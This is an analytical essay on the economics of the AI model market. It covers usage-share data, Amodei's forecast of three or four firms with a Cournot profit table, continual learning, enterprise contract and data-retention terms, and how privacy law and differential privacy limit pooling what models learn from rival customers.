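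Dividing use among several models looks much less common when use is measured by company. Demirer's team, which included two Microsoft employees, analyzed data on companies' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those using more than one still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these companies were mainly experimenting.

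During the study, Azure offered OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so a company that used GPT through Azure and bought Claude elsewhere could look like it had only one supplier. A company that used two versions of GPT would count as using several models, even though both came from OpenAI. The 90% figure is therefore a rough measure of companies' loyalty to a model and a poor measure of their loyalty to a developer.

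Different models lead in different uses, and Demirer's team found none that dominated every category. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. When requests are ranked by the intelligence of the model chosen, even the one at the 90th percentile went to a model well below the best available, because for many purposes the best model wasn't worth its price.

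Customers also pay for qualities that tests don't measure. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, but they accounted for less than 30% of use on OpenRouter. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests several explanations, including real differences in quality, the brand, and coding tools that worked better with Claude. Google also limited how much developers could use the free version of its new model, which may explain part of the difference.

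This is some evidence for Sutskever's view that rivals find different niches, but the niches are not the ones he described. Models differ in price, speed, style and coding ability, but developers have not divided up fields such as litigation and clinical trials. Each large developer sells a general model to every kind of customer. The market in 2026 is closest to the arrangement in which a few generalists compete.

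### Amodei's forecast of three or four firms

In the February interview, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the AI industry would not become a monopoly and would probably end up with "three, maybe four" companies, like cloud computing.

His argument starts from two ways markets become concentrated. A monopoly such as Facebook's usually comes from network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. He didn't think AI models had such effects, but they do have a very high cost of entry, which normally limits a market to a few firms. A newcomer might need $100 billion, and would risk failing to acquire the skills its rivals had spent years developing. If it succeeded, the added competition would lower the profits that had attracted it.

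He expected the survivors to keep moderate profits, and referred to the Cournot model, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price follows from the total. Suppose the customer who values an AI worker most would pay $a$ a year, demand grows steadily as the price falls, and running the worker costs $c$. With $n$ equal firms, the price and each firm's profit are

$$P_n=\frac{a+nc}{n+1},\qquad \pi_n=\frac{4}{(n+1)^2}\,\pi_1$$

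where $\pi_1$ is what a monopolist would earn. The table uses the earlier example of an AI that costs $5,000 a year to run and does work worth up to $100,000.

| Firms | Price of the AI worker | Profit of each firm, if a monopolist would earn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52,500 | 100 |
| 2 | $36,667 | 44 |
| 3 | $28,750 | 25 |
| 4 | $24,000 | 16 |
| 5 | $20,833 | 11 |

Firms must pay for developing new models out of these profits. If keeping up with the frontier costs each firm 20, three can survive, because with a fourth each would earn only 16. If it costs 15, four can survive. In this example, Amodei's forecast is right only if the cost is between about 11% and 25% of what a monopolist would earn. Above 44%, only one firm can survive, so high entry costs can also lead to the monopoly he rules out.

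The Cournot model fits AI fairly well because developers order data centres a year or two before they need them, so a leader can't suddenly serve everybody. Fradkin also thinks that limited capacity may keep one provider from capturing the market. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and that revenue arrived a year late, nothing could save his company from bankruptcy. Fear of bankruptcy would therefore limit how much computing even the company with the best learner ordered, at least until its revenue was certain enough to borrow against.

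Amodei also expected differences between models to protect profits. He said models are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles, which makes them less alike than rival cloud services. The usage data support this.

Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and they were losing money. Amodei answered with a hypothetical example. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money overall. On his account, the losses come from growth and would shrink when spending levelled off. Patel pointed out that a company that stopped training better models would soon have nothing special to sell. Amodei replied that companies would keep training new models, but each would cost roughly as much as the last.

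Amodei benefits if people believe this forecast. Anthropic would presumably be one of the three or four companies, and investors want to hear that it will earn steady profits. Regulators want to hear that it won't be a monopoly, and Amodei has said his lawyers never want him to use that word. His arguments can still be right, but he is poorly placed to judge whether a market of four is competitive enough.

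### When AI helps to build AI

Later versions of the forecast may depend instead on how much a company's coding model speeds up its own engineers. Patel asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model didn't pull away, if the model made its engineers so much faster. Amodei said the effect had been too small to matter. He guessed coding models sped up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the figure to keep rising.

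If only one company worked 20% faster, it would do 14.4 months of work in a year, and its lead would grow by 2.4 months. With a 5% speed-up, its lead would grow by about 18 days. With a 100% speed-up, it would gain a full year on its rivals every year, and they could no longer keep up just by copying its last model.

But rivals can buy the same help. Amodei acknowledged that several companies make good coding models and that Anthropic can't entirely prevent competitors from using Claude. That would limit the leader's advantage to whatever its unreleased model could do that the released ones couldn't. His estimates are also guesses about his own company. Patel reminded him of a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the results were visible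 in its releases. The programmers in that experiment used much weaker models than those on sale now.

He also described how his forecast could fail in the other direction. If AI models can build new AI models by themselves, that ability might spread through the whole economy. Anybody could then build anything, and no company in any industry would have lasting protection from competitors. Patel thought AI research might spread especially easily because it depends so much on raw intelligence, which would by then be plentiful. Amodei thought this would come long after the first very powerful systems.

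The same technology could therefore leave the market with one developer or thousands. If the leader keeps its best research AI for itself, it may pull ahead. If it sells access to that AI, or if rivals soon have one as good, entering the market becomes cheaper for everyone. Developers would still need chips and electricity, which may keep their number small even if research becomes cheap.

### What the record says about learners

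The changes of lead among AI developers so far are weak evidence about whether continual learning would produce one winner or many. Someone who expects many winners would have predicted these changes, but they are also compatible with continual learning producing a single winner later, because developers of frozen models have at most a slow data feedback loop.

Current models seem to lack the ability to learn continually. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and try to learn from their mistakes. In July Epoch reported little evidence that they improved. Notes and long context windows may work better in an office than in this game, but the result suggests that developers have so far competed with products that improve little the longer they are used.

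Amodei's forecast has the same weakness. He expects several firms partly because AI lacks the network effects that create monopolies, but learning across users would create such an effect. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will solve continual learning within a year or two, but he did not reconsider his forecast to account for this. High entry costs would still keep the number of firms small, but he would have less reason to expect three firms instead of one.

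New models reach a stable level of use within weeks, partly because customers lose little when they drop a model that doesn't learn from use. If models learned from each user and got better at serving that user, rapid adoption could help whichever model was best at the start and make it hard to displace later.

The habit of giving one model 90% of the work would also matter more if models learned from that work. If a company split its work 90 to 10 between two suppliers, the main supplier's model would get nine times as much experience. The second supplier's model would then make 1.9 times as many errors on a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, or 1.25 times as many with an exponent of 0.1. Using a second supplier only for experiments might not keep it competitive.

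A second supplier could try to gain more experience by cutting its price, as firms do in Hagiu and Wright's model. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate from the OpenRouter data is that when a company running an AI model cut its price by 1%, use of its service rose by only slightly more than 1%. Halving the price would then roughly double the experience gained, at least in the short run. The supplier would gain experience much more slowly than in Hagiu and Wright's model, where the better offer wins every customer at once.

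The time rivals take to copy a new system is probably the most useful part of the record. If rivals needed four to eight months to copy a continually learning model, and an instance needed six months to become useful in a typical job, the leader could be selling experienced instances in many occupations before others had started training their own. Rivals would reach the same level four to eight months later. That lead would be worth little if customers could leave at any time, but a great deal if they had signed five-year contracts.

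GitHub Copilot is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether the company with the most users to learn from wins the market. At the end of 2024 it had nearly all the customers in its market, which gave it the best opportunity to learn how programmers use AI. Competitors with far fewer users still took most of the market within a year. It isn't clear how much Microsoft used its customers' work to improve Copilot, which relied on models from other companies. If it used little, Copilot's decline shows only that having the most customers doesn't protect a company that fails to learn from them.

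## Who is allowed to learn from the work

A developer can pool only the experience that its customers and the law let it use. In late 2026, the leading developers train on consumers' chats unless the user objects, but their standard contracts keep them from learning from the work they do for businesses. The single winner Patel describes would need to learn from work at nearly every employer, so it would have to change those contracts or find a way around them.

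### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, bar the company from training models on what a business sends to Claude or on the answers it gets back. Both count as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must normally destroy on request. A business can allow Anthropic to train on its data by turning on Development Partner Mode, which is described in the *Service Specific Terms*, an undated supplement.

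OpenAI's policy has much the same effect. The June 2026 version of its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* commits the company not to train on business data by default. A business can opt in through the settings of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Under its 2025 terms for software developers, Google did not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, but it did use prompts from the free version, except in Europe.

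Consumer accounts have the opposite default. According to Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, Anthropic's consumer terms allow training unless the user turns it off. OpenAI and Google have had similar settings. An employee who pastes an office contract into a personal account may therefore let a developer train on text that the employer's own agreement excludes from training.

| Developer | Consumer chats | Business work | How long it keeps business data | What a business can opt into |
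|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Trains unless the user objects | No training | At least 30 days for its most capable models, with exceptions; nothing for eligible customers of its other models | Training on its data |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | Trains unless the user objects | No training by default | Depends on the product; nothing for eligible API customers | Training on its data |
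| Google (2025) | Trains unless the user objects | No training for paying customers | Depends on the product | Training, with the customer's permission |

An AI can't learn from work if nobody keeps a record of it. OpenAI lets owners of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts delete chats after a set period of at least 90 days, but warns that a short period leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to refer to. A business that insists on zero retention, where the developer keeps nothing, has to store its AI's memory itself or do without it.

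These terms could change quickly. Anthropic can revise its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, although not retroactively. A developer that solved continual learning could offer its best model only to customers who agreed to share what the model learned. Some customers already accept this kind of deal, as Cursor's users do by letting the company train on their reactions.

### Data and the lessons drawn from it

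The contracts are much clearer about text than about lessons. Suppose an insurer's AI learns that asking for two photographs of a damaged car catches more fraud. The claim files plainly belong to the insurer. If the AI writes the lesson in a note, that note is probably one of its outputs, so Anthropic could not train on it. But Anthropic might also learn from usage statistics that agents that request a second photograph have fewer disputes. Its commercial terms don't mention such lessons. The confidentiality clause would probably cover them if they came from the insurer's files, but the parties could easily disagree about how general a lesson must be before it stops being confidential.

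Feedback is another grey area, because Anthropic may freely use what customers tell it about the service. If a claims manager corrects the AI in a chat, the correction is protected input, but Anthropic may be free to use the same correction if the manager sends it as a complaint about the product.

The supplementary terms cover weights that change for one customer. Anthropic may offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), but only for that customer's use. That condition seems to rule out merging the weights of a thousand insurers' models. The terms were written for training that a customer orders, though, and don't mention a model that updates itself every night. They also class the training examples as the customer's content, but not the resulting model. An insurer that left could probably take its examples but might have to leave behind the weights trained on them.

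Customers own Claude's outputs, but they may not use the service to train competing models. A law firm wanting to train its own drafting model on two years of Claude's drafts would first need legal advice on whether that model would compete with Claude. This restriction makes it harder for customers to keep what is learned from their work and treat model developers as interchangeable.

### Why firms might keep their learning to themselves

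Herbie Bradley, an AI policy researcher, expects large companies to gain more from continual learning than the developers do. He made the argument on his blog, AI Pathways, in an essay about the economics of agent swarms written after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Bradley starts from Ronald Coase's 1937 account of why firms exist. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from somebody else. Information technology has lowered both costs, but he thinks it has lowered the cost of internal coordination more, and so favoured large firms. He expects AI agents to continue this trend. A company could give each department a model that learns from its work, merge the models, send the merged model back to the departments, and repeat. An agent advising the chief executive could then draw on knowledge from every department.

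Companies could merge their own models, but security and privacy would prevent them from combining their models with one another's. They would also have a commercial reason to refuse, because much valuable knowledge is local. If a company let a developer train on its methods, its rivals might soon rent a model that had learned them. Bradley adds that knowledge gets stale once it leaves the workplace, so a developer that pays former bankers to recreate financial models gets a poor copy of what working bankers know.

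Nadella made a similar case in June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He said a company's tacit knowledge is its protection from competitors, and that each company needs its own learning system and sole ownership of the gains. He thought a company's private tests of good work might be its most important intellectual property. A company can use those tests to compare several suppliers' models on the same task and switch to the best. He described an agent for the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes in which a model with 5 billion weights did as well as one with 500 billion. Microsoft sells the platform for this work, and Nadella agreed that the deepest customisation works only with Microsoft's own models, so a customer that stopped depending on OpenAI might come to depend on Microsoft.

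Bradley's argument is stronger for large companies than for small ones. Suppose one firm has 40% of an industry's experience, 60 others have 1% each, and errors follow a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3. If all the firms pooled their experience, the large firm's errors would fall by 24% and each small firm's by 75%. The large firm could reasonably refuse. But if the 60 small firms pooled among themselves, each would go from making three times as many errors as the large firm to making 11% fewer. A developer that organised such a pool would sell small clinics and local accountants something they could never produce alone, and these firms have much less to lose by sharing than large ones do.

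Bradley also imagines markets in which companies sell access to what their agents have learned. Companies could do this and still hoard that knowledge from their rivals, consistent with his claim about hoarding, if they sold only to firms they don't compete with. Suppose a fraud-detection method earns an insurer $10 million a year while no other firm has it, but would earn the insurer and its five rivals only $1 million each if they all had it. Sharing the method would cost the insurer $9 million, and the rivals together would pay at most $5 million, so no developer could profitably buy it and resell it to them. An insurer in another country might pay $3 million, and selling to it would cost the first insurer nothing because the two don't share customers. Lessons could therefore spread widely across countries and industries while direct rivals kept theirs from each other.

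### Whether businesses avoided Claude Fable

Bradley argues that companies guard their information, and claims as evidence that most enterprises did not use Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it did require 30 days' storage, to detect attacks spread over several sessions and accounts, and it promised not to train on the data. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft kept its own staff from using the model while selling it to customers. Harvey offered it only to law firms that accepted the terms, and Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted "a giant no on client work".

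Whether retention kept *most* enterprises away is much less certain. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer three days after the launch and did not restore access until 1 July. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a US export restriction. Price also mattered. *Anthropic's Flagship Fable 5 Model Sees Low Enterprise Adoption* (0dev), a second-hand summary of data from the payments company Ramp, put Fable 5 at 11% of businesses' AI spending two months after launch and attributed the low figure to cheaper alternatives. A share of spending doesn't show how many businesses used the model. Some large companies clearly stayed away because of retention, but this evidence doesn't establish that most did, as Bradley claims.

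The companies that did stay away may not have been hoarding knowledge in his sense. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, reports that regulated businesses have to notify their own customers and change contracts when they add a firm that stores their data. Many also work under rules about who may see legal or medical material. A bank could object for those reasons without believing that Anthropic wanted to learn its trade. But if businesses resist 30 days' storage even with a promise not to train, many would presumably resist a request to train.

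Anthropic backed down, and on 23 November it began to roll out a system in which customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of an attack and, if it finds any, sends Anthropic an alert but not the conversation. A developer could collect lessons in the same way, with software that reads the work on the customer's side and sends back only general findings.

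Competition helped the customers win. In August, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor misuse without keeping data, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had named this possibility as a business risk. If one developer's AI learned much better than everyone else's, a hospital that refused its terms would have to accept a worse AI. Customers' power to refuse therefore protects well against a lead that grows slowly, but it could fail against the sudden, large lead that Patel and Nadella worry about.

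OpenAI is also testing a system that would hide customers' prompts from the company even while its computers process them. If such systems become common, a developer that wants to learn from its customers will have to persuade them to change the technology as well as the contract.

### How a developer could learn anyway

A developer that can't use its customers' work can pay people to produce something similar. In 2025 OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to build financial models and write instructions for its AI. In early 2026 it also asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, with confidential details removed. These files are closer to what the jobs involve than newly made examples are, but many of them belong to the contractors' employers, and a contractor may misjudge what counts as confidential.

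Discounts are easier to organise. In 2025 OpenAI offered some API customers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models if they shared their inputs and outputs. At GPT-4o's output price that year, a million tokens cost $10. That might persuade a student or a small startup, but not an insurer with a secret worth $10 million. A developer with a continual learner could offer a few employers in each occupation much more, such as a year of free work.

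A developer that buys a business gets control of its records and the cooperation of its staff, as SpaceX did when it bought Cursor. OpenAI took a less direct route in December 2025. It acquired a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-services firms, and agreed to place its own researchers and engineers inside them. Bradley thinks such roll-ups, which buy many firms in one industry and run them with AI, are a sensible bet, but he expects existing large companies to benefit more from them than AI developers. The records still come with obligations, because a developer that bought an accounting firm would take on the firm's duties to its clients.

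A developer could also enter the trade itself, as Reed expects. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has done this in drug design with Isomorphic Labs, which raised $600 million in March 2025. Anthropic tried it that year with a small shop in its office, which Claude ran for about a month at a loss. A developer that runs its own business sees how each decision turns out and can learn from it without a customer's permission. But learning 923 occupations this way would be expensive, because the developer would have to run hundreds of businesses, some of them in competition with its customers. Most US states also allow only lawyers to own law firms.

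With these routes available, contracts alone are unlikely to keep a rich developer out of a field. The routes are also expensive, and a developer has to pay for them separately in each field. Several companies can afford to hire bankers, so this favours a few wealthy generalists over one dominant company.

### What the law adds to the contracts

In the European Union, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a supplier that handles personal data for a client to process the data only on the client's documented instructions. A developer that used one hospital's patient records to improve its product for other hospitals would be acting for its own purposes, so it would become legally responsible for the data in its own right and need its own legal basis for using them. Keeping only the trained weights might not remove these obligations. In December 2024 the European Data Protection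 Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract the data from it.

Professional secrecy can be stricter, because it covers companies' secrets as well as personal data. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the case into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. It also warned about leaks between lawyers in the same firm, some of whom may not be allowed to know about each other's cases. Law firms and banks with such internal barriers could not freely merge their departments' models, which weakens Bradley's contrast between merging inside firms and merging between them.

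Competition law can limit what rivals learn about each other. RealPage, a US company, sold landlords software that recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. The terms apply only to RealPage, but they suggest how a regulator might treat an AI that advises many rivals. A pooled AI that had learned to read scans would raise few competition concerns, but one that had learned every hospital's prices and then advised all of them on what to charge would raise serious ones.

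### Two law firms with the same supplier

Suppose two rival law firms, Adams and Baker, hire AI lawyers from the same supplier. Over a year, the copy at Adams learns that one client would settle its case for $40 million and that a local judge loses patience with long briefs. It also learns how to word a clause so that a seller can't hide pension debts. The settlement figure is the client's secret, the judge's habits are useful local knowledge, and wording the clause is a skill any lawyer could use.

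With private memory, the copy at Adams writes all this in notes that only Adams can open. Nothing reaches Baker, and Adams can take the notes to a cheaper supplier. Bradley points out that Adams could also use the notes with Claude and ChatGPT at once, but would have to pay each supplier to learn the same things if the learning were stored in the weights. If most firms chose private memory, model developers would have to compete mainly on price and general ability.

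With separate weights, the supplier updates a model for Adams every night and keeps a different one for Baker. Again, nothing learned from one firm reaches the other. Adams gets a model with skills that are hard to write down, but it would lose those skills if it switched suppliers. This switching cost of within-user learning could let several suppliers each keep their own law firms.

With full pooling, the supplier merges both copies every night. Baker's AI now words the pension clause well and writes shorter briefs for the judge. If Baker represents the other side in the settlement, its AI may also advise holding out for $40 million, and nobody could say where the figure came from. Adams would have broken its duty to its client unless the client had agreed. Because this is across-user learning, the supplier with the most firms would tend to win the field. That supplier would be a specialist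 if it pooled only legal work, and could become Patel's generalist if it pooled work from every occupation.

| Arrangement | What Baker's copy gets from Adams | What Adams loses if it changes supplier | Likely market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Nothing | Little | Customers keep the learning, and suppliers are interchangeable |
| Separate weights | Nothing | Skills stored in the weights | Several suppliers, each with customers that rarely leave |
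| Full pooling | Skills, local knowledge and possibly secrets | Access to everybody's pooled experience | One leading supplier in law, or in every field |

The supplier would want to pool the clause and leave out the $40 million. People can check written notes for secrets before sharing them, but they can't easily do this with weights. Differential privacy, which Bradley mentions as an important technique for exchanging knowledge, puts a mathematical limit on what can leak. If $D$ is the full set of training records and $D'$ is the same set without one client's records, a training method $M$ must satisfy

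$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results, and also with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how strict the limit is. If it is 0.1, then including the client's case can make the finished model at most 10.5% more likely to have any particular property, such as a tendency to suggest $40 million. If 50 clients' cases all teach the same thing, the limit loosens to $e^{5}$, or about 148 times, so the model can learn the lesson properly.

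The pension clause would survive if enough clients had needed it. But a lesson from a single unusual case would disappear almost as completely as the secret, because the method treats them the same way. The search-engine studies found that extra data helped most with rare cases. A supplier that pooled lessons this carefully would mostly spread those that rivals with a few hundred clients could also gather, while the rare ones would stay with the firms that had learned them.
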